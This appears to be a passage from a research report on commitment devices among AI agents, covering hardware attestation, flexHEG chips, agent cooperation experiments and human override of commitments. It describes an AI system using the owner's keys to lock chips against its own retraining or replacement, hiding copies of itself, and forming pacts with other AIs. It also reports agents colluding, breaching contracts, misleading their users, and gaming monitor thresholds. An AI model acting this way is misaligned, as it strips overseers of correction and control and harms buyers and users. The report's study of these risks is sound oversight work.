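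The choice of who can read the chip's statement matters most. If the statement is readable and the maker's root certificate is public, two AI systems can check each other directly. They need no one's approval, and others may not know the exchange took place. Researchers are already working on mutual checks for ordinary business. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes methods for agents from different organisations to verify each other's enclaves without leaking sensitive data to each other or to a central verifier. *AI Identity* (2026) discusses CrossGuard, which lets enclaves on Intel and AMD chips establish trust in each other without shared trust infrastructure.

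A maker could instead have the chip encrypt its statement so that only a registered inspector can read it. An AI agent that wanted to know what another was running would then have to ask the inspector, who could refuse or first ask what the check was for. People would therefore control who uses the tool and who sees its evidence.

The inspector's answers would need protection too. If the inspector signs an answer in a way that anyone can check, a registered company could pass it to an unregistered AI system. The inspector could instead send the answer privately, in a form that proves nothing to a third party.

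A bigger difficulty is that agents can use one approved check to make agreements the inspector never approved. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* explains that the two sides can set up an encrypted channel once the attestation succeeds. Two purchasing agents might get approval for a delivery contract and then use the channel to agree never to bid against each other. To prevent this, the inspector would have to approve only programs that limit what the agents can send, for example to an order form with fixed fields. If a program let two language models exchange free text, they could use it to make almost any agreement.

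### Who may request attestation today

Intel used to run a restricted service that checked the signature on evidence sent by users of its older enclaves. Users had to register with Intel for an identification number and a key, and commercial products needed a licence from Intel. Intel shut the service down on 2 April 2025.

Intel's current system is much more open. It lets other organisations build their own checking services, and Intel mentions peer-to-peer networks that don't want to rely on a single verifier. Intel still supplies the certificates and revocation lists, but through a public interface.

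NVIDIA has slightly tightened access to its attestation services. In 2025 it announced that they would require an account key from 15 August and that it would slow down requests without one, citing reliability and security. Its free research service is for internal testing and development only. NVIDIA also records the IP address of anyone who uses its cloud verifier and the chip's unique identity, which gives it some evidence of who is checking which chip.

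Customers can run a verifier on their own machines, an option Intel's checking service offers, but Intel says the local verifier still gets its expected measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore has a practical way to restrict access. It doesn't appear to do this to keep AI systems out. An account key alone wouldn't keep them out, because it shows which account made a request, and an AI agent may be operating that account.

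No government appears to restrict who may request attestation. American legislators have been more concerned with where chips end up. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require certain chips to have a way of verifying their location. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed an amendment that would have the Commerce Department first assess the available security mechanisms (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Such laws could put more verification hardware into chips without specifying who may use it.

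### Selling an invention without giving it away

Restricting attestation could block some valuable trades. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to a buyer, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay for it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents negotiate the sale inside an enclave.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. In the model, the investor can copy anything the inventor reveals, and no court will stop the copying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and gets 40, and the investor gets nothing.

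With an enclave, the sale works as follows:

1. The inventor gives its agent the invention, and the investor gives its own agent a budget.
2. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent.
3. The agents negotiate a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave sends the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor.
5. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything, including what the investor's agent has learned.

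A human expert couldn't offer the same protection, because a person can't forget an idea on request.

The model assumes the agents split the gain from trade equally. The gain here is 60, so the inventor gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the investor gets 30. More generally, if the inventor can realise a fraction *α* of the value alone, its share of the full value is (1 + *α*)/2. Both sides do better than they would without the enclave.

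The agents don't have to negotiate perfectly. The budget stops the investor's agent from greatly overpaying, and the inventor's agent can reject a price that is too low. In one example, the best possible invention is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 60%. Without a budget limit, the investor expects to lose money once its agent's payment errors reach 0.4, but with the limit it still expects a gain until they reach 0.6.

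The enclave also has to be secure enough for the secret it holds. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret between enclaves from different providers, so that *k* providers would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability *p* of detection, the chance that all *k* go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each colluder then gains an equal share of the secret's value *ω*. If anyone notices, each pays a penalty *C*. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

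(1 − *p*)^*k* × *ω*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] × *C*.

The table shows the most valuable secret that this arrangement protects when the penalty is $1 million.

| Providers that must collude | 20% chance of detecting each breach | 1% chance of detecting each breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $2.9 million | $92,000 |
| 5 | $10.3 million | $258,000 |

The formula treats the breaches as independent. If one flaw affects every provider's chips in the same way, adding providers helps much less.

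This trade could still work under a rule that only registered inspectors may read attestations. The inventor and the investor are usually people or companies, so they can register as inspectors or hire one. The inspector would confirm that the enclave is running an approved sales program, without having to see the invention. The parties would have to pay a fee, wait for the check and reveal that they are negotiating. That burden is probably small compared with the value of a major invention, but it could be too much for a minor one.

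Deletion is harder to combine with human control. If the two agents added a side contract to the sale, the enclave would erase the record a court needs to discover it. The enclave could keep an encrypted copy that only a court can open, but the inventor would then have to trust the court with the secret. A simpler solution is a program that can release only the agreed price and the invention. The agents could then take no other message out of the enclave, except a short one hidden in the last digits of the price.

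### How far to trust an enclave

Researchers have broken the protections of the main commercial enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that a team with physical access to the machines had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. The team could use these keys to undermine NVIDIA's protections too, and run AI workloads without any enclave. Two other attacks on enclaves had come out in the preceding weeks.

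Someone who steals an attestation key can sign false statements that the other side can't distinguish from true ones, because the signature and certificate are valid and the measurement is the expected one. The hardware maker can revoke the key, but only after somebody discovers the theft. The other side can therefore trust an attestation from a commercial enclave only as far as it trusts the people who can physically reach the machine.

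This matters much more when the party making the promise owns the building than when a customer rents a server from a large cloud company with no interest in the deal. In the invention example, an owner who can break into its own enclave unnoticed brings *p* close to zero, so the enclave protects almost nothing. Stephenson and colleagues recommend additional evidence that the machine is in a cloud provider's data centre.

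These weaknesses also make enclaves less useful for pacts between AI systems. Most AI agents run on machines that people own and can open. An agent that receives an attestation from another can't rule out that people forged it, perhaps to test whether the recipient would join a pact. The same doubt makes it harder for a lab to convince an AI system that the lab's promises are genuine. Better physical security would remove the doubt in both cases.

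### Chips that hold their owners to a promise

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called flexHEG, that even a hostile government couldn't secretly alter. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small second chip that can read the data and instructions going in and out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase its secret keys, and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The proposal is for rival states that want to limit dangerous AI development but don't trust each other, or any inspector, to look inside their data centres.

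In its simplest form, the guarantee processor only reports what the chip has done. For example, it could prove that a company used less than a certain amount of computation to train a model. Each processor attaches a log to the data it sends, listing how many operations each chip contributed. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. From the log, A can calculate the correct total of 3,000. If the chips passed along only a running total, A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000.

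The processor can also enforce a ruleset, a list of conditions that the chip's work must meet. If the rules cap the size of a training run, the processor blocks any operation that would exceed the cap. This works only for rules about the computation itself. A chip can't detect whether a person will use a list of security flaws to repair a system or to attack it.

A binding commitment is a ruleset that the owner chooses and cannot remove for a fixed period. For example, a lab could commit for 90 days not to use 10,000 of its chips to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The chips would attest to this commitment, so a rival lab could check the rule and its end date. An ordinary enclave proves what is running now, but its owner can usually stop the program at any time. With flexHEG, stopping the program would not free the owner to use the chips for something else.

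Two labs may each want to commit only if the other does. Petrie and colleagues consider this condition difficult to build into the chips, and suggest that the labs take turns instead. The first lab could commit 1,000 of its chips, then the second could commit 1,000, and so on. Neither lab would ever have committed over 1,000 more chips than the other, so going first is much less risky.

Taking turns can fail if both labs know which turn is the last. Once the first lab has finished, the second gains nothing by committing its final 1,000 chips. The first lab can foresee this and hold back its own final batch, and the same reasoning can lead both labs to hold back earlier batches. Renewable commitments avoid a known last turn. If each lab renews its 90-day commitment after 60 days, each also gets 30 days' warning when the other fails to renew.

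All this would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work. If work started in January 2027, the new chips would reach that point sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster but probably less secure.

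People would also have to guard the factories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests very thorough testing of a random one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 3,000, the chance rises to 95%. But an attacker who only wants to steal one powerful model may need a single altered device, which this test would almost certainly miss.

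### Who may change the rules

Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which a guarantee processor installs an update to its rules only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties sign it. The processor checks each signature against a list of public keys and counts each party once. An update can also change the list, so whoever controls enough keys can decide who will control the chips later.

For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest a stricter arrangement. A small group of major states or blocs would act as approvers, and all of them would have to sign any new rules. Each set of rules would expire after about three months, and the chips would then lock. A majority could extend the current rules, so that no single state could lock the chips by refusing to sign. With five approvers, three would have to refuse before the chips locked.

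Expiry also forces owners to install updates they would rather ignore. Shorter terms let the approvers act sooner but make more work for data centres, especially those without an internet connection. With a three-month term, a refusal might take up to three months to take effect, which is too slow to stop a pact that AI systems carry out within hours.

How much people control therefore depends on which form of flexHEG they build.

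| Power | Owner commits its own chips | Several states set the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the device | Anyone with the owner's keys | Anyone with the owner's keys, and a licence where the rules require one |
| Which terms it accepts | Any rule the processor can check | Rules that every approver has signed |
| Who sees the evidence | Anyone the owner chooses | Anyone the owner chooses, and inspectors if the rules require it |
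| Who enforces | The guarantee processor | The guarantee processor |
| Who may override | Nobody until the commitment ends | The approvers, by changing the rules or letting them expire |

Designers of a combined system would have to decide whether the states' new rules can cancel an owner's commitment. If they can, the other party to the commitment has to trust the states as well as the hardware. If they can't, a harmful commitment lasts until its term ends.

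### If an AI system acts as the owner

A guarantee processor accepts a key whether a person or an AI system is using it. A company might give an AI system its keys so that the system can manage a data centre. An AI system might also steal the keys, or persuade an employee to sign something they don't understand.

With the owner's keys, an AI system could commit the company's chips to run only its current version, which would stop the company from using them to retrain or replace it. A second AI system in another company could do the same in return, with the two taking turns committing chips and checking each step by attestation. They would then have a binding pact, enforced by hardware that people built to restrain one another.

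An AI system with the owner's keys could also misuse controlled deployment, which lets one state run another's model privately on its own chips without being able to copy it. The state that developed the model can make this access irrevocable. The AI system might use this feature to place a copy of itself in another company's data centre, where its own company could not see what the copy was doing or withdraw it.

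People could still cut the power, but they would lose the use of the chips until the commitment ended. If 10,000 chips each rent for $2 an hour, losing them for 90 days would cost about $43 million. Opening the enclosures might destroy the chips. A company facing such losses might leave the AI system running.

Designers could limit the damage by capping the length of commitments. With a seven-day limit, the same company would lose about $3.4 million. But a one-week commitment would be of little use to two states that want assurance about a training run lasting several months. They would need to renew it repeatedly, and either could leave within a week.

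Another safeguard is to require a second signature, from a court or regulator, before any commitment takes effect. The institution could keep its key on a device that works only when an official is physically present, which would make it much harder for an AI system to sign alone. Someone would still have to read the terms, because an official who signs whatever an AI assistant recommends is leaving the decision to the assistant.

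## How much do AI agents cooperate when an outside institution sets and enforces the terms?

Language-model agents cooperate much more when an outside mechanism makes their agreements binding. There is far less evidence on human control, because in most experiments the agents write the terms themselves and software enforces them instantly.

### What agents do when nobody enforces the deal

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep contracts that nobody enforces. A customer pays a caterer in instalments over eleven weeks, and either can stop honouring the contract at any time. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles under ready-made contracts. Each model's partner was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did.

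The models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and they broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, usually because it withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Breaches stayed common even when the contracts were easy to keep.

Telling the models not to breach first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the models also earned less, so a principal who cares only about profit has a reason to leave out such instructions.

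### Four mechanisms in the same games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games: a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and a pricing game in which two sellers can undercut each other. The players were six versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen from 2025 or earlier, each told to maximise its own points.

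- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and remember the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Each player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

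In the spare-parts game, a mediator could work like the escrow agent, sending both firms' parts if both delegate and holding a firm's parts back if it delegates alone. A contract could require a firm that sends nothing to compensate a firm that sends. As with the court's fine, a payment above 1 makes sending parts the better choice, but the money goes to the cheated firm.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

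| Mechanism | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences in results reflect how well these models used them. After selection, repetition did almost as well as contracts, even though it needs no outside enforcer. Outside enforcement therefore helped most in mixed groups, where some models played badly.

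The agents wrote the terms themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group then voted, with each agent free to approve several proposals. The software enforced the winning contract if the players accepted it, and no person reviewed the terms. The study therefore tests outside enforcement, but not terms set by people.

Tewolde and colleagues found that in most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and that a single well-designed proposal was often enough. An institution could perhaps supply that proposal as a standard template, though they did not test this.

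Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so some of its gain came from the other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A reviewer who checked only that every party had accepted the terms would miss this kind of imbalance.

### Contracts in code and contracts in prose

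The form of a contract also affects how much it helps. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square required paying a chip of the same colour, but one player started with red chips and the other with blue. The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, and without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises.

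The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game, and a language model turned the contract into a structured file. Software transferred the chips automatically, and a player who had run out of chips to transfer scored zero. The pair's average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

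In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language and a judge model decided at each move whether it applied. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with coded contracts. Agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer other trades, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

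These results come from small and mostly older models, but they suggest that terms written in code may work better for agents. A judge or regulator would probably find prose easier to review, so an institution might need both versions and a way to check that they match.

### Fines for dividing a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a market experiment in which people wrote the rules. Two AI-run firms sell the same two goods and choose how much of each to produce every round. Under this setup, called Cournot competition, the price of a good falls as its total output rises. The firms can't talk to each other, so any collusion has to be tacit.

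Suppose, as in the earlier experiment on which the market is based, that two firms sell the same two goods and each good's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of that good. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper good is different for each firm. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. The price of each good is about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round.

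If each firm instead makes only its cheaper good, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. Together the firms gain 711 a round by dividing the market, and buyers lose 889.

The researchers used two measures to look for market division. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a good, and specialisation is how unevenly a firm splits its output between the two goods. They compared both with the levels expected under competition and sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example, concentration rises 86%, from 0.54 under competition to 1 when the firms divide the market, which is enough for tier 4.

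Three regimes governed the firms:

- **Ungoverned:** The firms simply maximised profit.
- **Written prohibition:** Each firm's prompt also contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division.
- **Enforced rules:** A public file, called a governance graph, listed the standings a firm could have, what would move it from one to another, and the penalties.

Under the enforced rules, a program checked each round's public market data for signs of collusion. A second program gave offending firms a warning, then a fine, then a temporary suspension. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm could earn credits towards a lower fine by competing again for two rounds. Both firms received a notice of their standing every round.

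In the example, a firm gains 356 by dividing the market, and the lowest fine would be 630. That fine deters the firm only if the chance of detection is above 56%. With the highest fine, a 20% chance is enough.

Each regime had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
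| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition had little effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The models that Sajja and colleagues tested responded much better to instructions, perhaps because withholding an agreed payment is an obvious breach, whereas a firm can gradually come to divide a market without treating it as collusion. The results may also differ because the two studies used different models.

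The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, with at least one penalty or warning in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms evidently did not just read the rules and comply.

The measurement also has a weakness. The researchers scored the results on concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the program monitored to detect violations. Firms could learn to stay just inside the thresholds while still overcharging buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming. Measuring the prices buyers paid would be a more direct test.

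Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a commitment device under human control, because people chose the terms and the penalties. But nobody could override the program during a run, and the firms had no useful agreement to make with each other. The result is evidence that outside rules can suppress a harmful arrangement, but it doesn't show how much good cooperation the same rules would block.

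### Strategies that everyone can read

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, studied a version of the dictator game in which players can read each other's strategies, written in plain language. In the standard game, one player receives a sum of money and decides whether to share it, and the other has no say. In Glass's version, each player submits a short document explaining when it would share. A language model reads both documents and makes the decision that the dictator's document calls for.

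The dictator either keeps the full sum of 60 or gives away half. A player's utility from an amount *v* is ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's utility by ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, and raises the recipient's by ln 31, or about 3.43. A player gains about as much from receiving half once as they lose by sharing five times.

If strategies were secret, a dictator could not reward a generous recipient, and keeping everything would always yield 0.68 more. When strategies are open, other players can recognise one that keeps everything and refuse it. In a tournament where nine strategies each played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself, the one that never shares came last.

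| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators, but not with those who also share with exploiters | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

The table leaves out four other conditional strategies, which scored between 52.9 and 56.3. The benchmark for secret strategies is theoretical, so the tournament is better evidence about which open strategies do well than about how much openness helps.

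The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, could influence the outcome when the agents' rules allowed more than one. When two copies of Mirror meet, each will share if the other will, so "both share" and "both keep everything" are equally consistent. Löb's theorem settles the similar case for two copies of DupocBot, but here the judge decided that both would share. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, reached the same decisions as the judge in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, respectively.

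The judge makes every decision from the documents, so no player can promise to share and then keep the money. Whoever chooses the judge has the power to enforce the terms and much of the power to set them. People held some of that power in this tournament, where the rules banned secret handshakes, such as a keyword that tells allied strategies to cooperate. But AI models wrote some of the documents in the strategy pool, and an AI model interpreted the strategies.

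Openness also helped strategies exclude others. Cooperation coalition keeps everything when it meets Generous, because Generous shares with exploiters. In simulations with strong selection, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a third conditional strategy came to dominate about 80% of starting populations, and Generous almost disappeared.

### Rules by vote and rules from outside

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) comes closer to comparing rules written by different parties. Six agents either had no rules, proposed and voted on their own, or received a fixed set from outside. An automated search program wrote the outside rules beforehand by testing many versions.

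In one game, agents could put tokens into a shared pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. The researchers scored each run on a combined measure of output, survival and freedom from conflict, whose maximum is about 0.60.

| What 10 tokens in the pool become | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 7.5 tokens | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

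The outside rules required every agent to contribute everything and to punish those who did not. This worked well while contributions created value. When the researchers changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, the rules still required them, and the group with outside rules did worst. The voting agents could see the change and adapt, but they never proposed a punishment in 30 runs across three games.

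Human institutions can also impose penalties that the parties would not choose for themselves, and their rules can also fall out of date. But a program wrote the outside rules here, and the two sets of rules differed in content, so the scores do not isolate the effect of who wrote the rules. Content alone can matter a great deal. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the rules of exchange in a simulated market shifted outcomes about as much as large differences between model families.

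| Study | Who wrote the terms | Who or what enforced them | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | The agents, by proposal and vote | Software | Most players, some far more than others |
| Wyse and colleagues | The agents, by negotiation | Software, with a judge model for prose contracts | Mainly the weaker player |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | The researchers | Software | Probably buyers, while the firms earned less |
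| Glass | Authors of the strategies, including AI models | A judge model | Mainly conditional cooperators |
| Niranjani and colleagues | The agents, or a search program | Mostly the agents themselves | The group, if the rules suited the game |

Cooperation rose most in the studies that let agents write their own terms. The study in which people wrote the terms measured how well those terms prevented harm. Together, these results suggest that a commitment device under human control could both increase cooperation and prevent harm, but no single experiment in the table demonstrates this.

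### What changes when a user has to consent

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, varied whether a user had to approve an agent's deal. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as haggling over a bicycle. In one condition, an agent negotiated alone from written instructions. In the other, it could consult a user, played by another language model, during the talks, and the user had to consent before the deal was final.

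The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Most of this advantage seems to come from what the user told the agent, and little from the consent step. When the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", that side earned 0.3% less. When the user had a proper conversation with the agent at the start and then gave neutral replies, it earned 7.0% more.

One side can also earn more without the two sides cooperating better. The largest gains came in haggling over a price and splitting $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two games where both sides could benefit from trading items they valued differently, having a user made no significant difference.

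The users could not see the messages between the two sides, so they had to rely on their agents. Agents misled or improperly pressured their own users in 14.3% of games, for instance by misreporting an offer, and bad conduct towards the other side roughly doubled. A person who approves an agreement should therefore see its actual terms, not just the agent's summary.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) also varies the role of AI in negotiation, comparing advisers, coaches and delegates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. These percentages measure reviewing effort and don't show how many deals would expire while the agents waited for a reviewer.

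### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to give agents the same commitment device with and without human approval of the terms, or to measure what they lose by waiting for that approval. Research on people offers a precedent. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) traces how experiments on punishment in groups moved from rules imposed by the experimenter to rules the participants chose, often by vote.

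The missing experiment could start from the contracts in CoopEval. It would need outsiders who lose from some agreements, like the buyers in the Cournot market, and trades that lose value over time. In every condition, agents would draft the contracts and the same software would enforce them. Only the approval would differ:

1. The agents vote, and the winning contract takes effect at once.
2. The agents vote, but the contract takes effect only after the time a human review would take.
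3. People choose from the same kind of drafts, or reject them all, and the contract takes effect after the same wait.

The difference between the first two conditions would measure the harm caused by delay, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of human judgement, including the harmful contracts that people block and the useful ones they reject by mistake.

Suppose agents draft 100 contracts. Ninety are useful and worth 10 each, and the other ten each harm outsiders by 50 more than they benefit the parties. Reviewers block six of the harmful contracts, which prevents a net loss of 300. They also reject 5% of the useful ones, and the delay destroys a share *d* of the value of the useful ones they approve, so review forfeits 900 × (0.05 + 0.95*d*).

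If *d* is 10%, the cost is about 131 and approval is clearly worthwhile. If *d* is 40%, the cost is 387 and people would do better to let the agents approve their own contracts. The break-even point is a *d* of about 30%. These inputs are all invented, and the experiment would replace them with measurements.

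## Can a commitment bind if a human institution may override it?

A commitment device is credible because it takes away a choice. Once a buyer's money is in escrow, for example, the buyer can't decide to keep it. Human control gives some of that choice to a judge, a regulator or a group of key holders, so anyone who relies on the promise has to guess what those people will do.

### How an outsider can undo a commitment

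Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why giving up a choice can be an advantage. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

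The third party is the weak point, because the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if they refuse. The third party would get nothing from a sale at that price, so they are better off taking the money.

A court that might cancel the bet weakens it too. If the buyer expects the court to cancel it with probability *w*, the expected forfeit is 5,000(1 − *w*). Buying the house for slightly over $16,000 is worth almost $4,000 to the buyer, so the bet no longer holds the price down once *w* is above 0.2. Schelling imagines institutions that would solve this problem by building their business on a reputation for never renegotiating.

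But outside authority also makes many promises possible. Schelling observes that a company's "right" to be sued gives it the power to make promises, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue. An AI agent's principal gains the same power by accepting a court's authority over the agent's deals.

### The price of an override

An institution that sometimes waives penalties has to set them higher, as does a court that misses some breaches. In the spare-parts game, if the institution lets a penalty *F* stand with probability *q*, a firm does better by cooperating when *qF* is greater than 1, whatever the other firm does.

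If the institution waives one penalty in five, the penalty *F* has to be above 1.25 instead of 1. If it waives half, *F* has to be above 2. The override weakens the commitment, but the commitment still binds if the penalty can rise enough to make up for the waivers.

Sometimes the penalty can't rise. Schelling mentions a contractor with no assets, who can't convincingly promise to pay damages. A firm that owns nothing beyond a deposit of 4 can lose at most 4, so *q* has to be above 1/4. If cheating gains the firm 3 instead of 1, *q* has to be above 3/4, and the deposit won't deter cheating if the institution waives a third of penalties.

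Occasional waivers are more likely to stop a deal when cheating could cause irreversible harm. Suppose a firm that sends its parts gains 2 if its partner does the same and loses 1 if the partner cheats, so the deal is worth making as long as the chance of cheating is below 2/3. If the firm is sharing a trade secret instead, and would lose 98 from a leak, that chance has to be below 2%. Even a small increase in cheating caused by occasional waivers could then stop the deal.

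The most serious difficulty is that people may be least willing to enforce the largest penalties. Suppose, for example, that a penalty of size *F* has a 1 − *F*/20 chance of standing.

| Penalty | Chance that it stands | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 16 | 20% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0% | 0 |

Raising the penalty above 10 weakens the device, and no penalty deters a breach that gains more than 5. An institution with an excellent record on small contracts can therefore be useless for large ones.

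### Kings who could cancel their own debts

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied this problem in seventeenth-century England, where the king could in practice override his own promises. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for a year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get the principal back until 1628, after his son Charles I had cut the interest rate to 8%.

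A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this reason is weakest in a major war, when a ruler who may not survive cares little about future loans. Suppose defaulting would save a king 40 now, and access to loans is worth 10 in each later year. If he values each year at 90% of the year before, that access is worth 90 to him now, and he repays. If a war lowers that figure to 50%, it is worth only 10 and he defaults.

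In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to William and Mary, and Parliament gained much more control over the Crown. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament, which represented wealthy people, also won the right to audit government spending. From 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's loan accounts, which made it hard for the government to draw on a new loan while defaulting on an old one.

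Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, largely because of a war with France. Yet the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

Historians dispute how much of this the revolution caused. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports objections that the most important reforms came before the revolution and that interest rates did not fall sharply after it. It defends the idea of a revolutionary change but credits different reforms. North and Weingast themselves mention that the Crown owed over £1 million by 1672, when it partly defaulted.

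After the revolution, the government could still override the terms of a loan in a crisis, but only if Parliament, which represented people like the lenders, agreed. North and Weingast think Parliament refrained from abusing this power because other bodies could block it: only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts protected private rights. Human-held devices could likewise require consent to an override from someone who represents the people with most to lose from it. Consumers and others outside a contract would also need a representative, because no party to the contract has a reason to speak for them.

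### Threats that nobody can stop

Schelling advises making a threat believable by leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because the other side will notice any loophole. The Soviet Dead Hand system took this reasoning close to its limit by automating much of the decision to retaliate, which created the risk of retaliating in response to a false alarm.

A human override can make an automatic threat much safer with only a small loss of credibility. An automatic retaliation system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have a 26% chance of launching at least one mistaken attack over 30 years. Suppose a person could override it, and stopped nine in ten false alarms but also withheld retaliation after a fifth of real attacks. The chance of a mistaken attack would fall to 3%. If retaliation would do 100 units of harm to an attacker, the threat would deter any attack worth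 less than 80 to the attacker, down from 100 without the override.

The person may do much worse than this in practice, as the American missile operators did in 2003 when they trusted their automated system. When events move too fast for anyone to decide, people can set a stopping rule in advance. In May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. An exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

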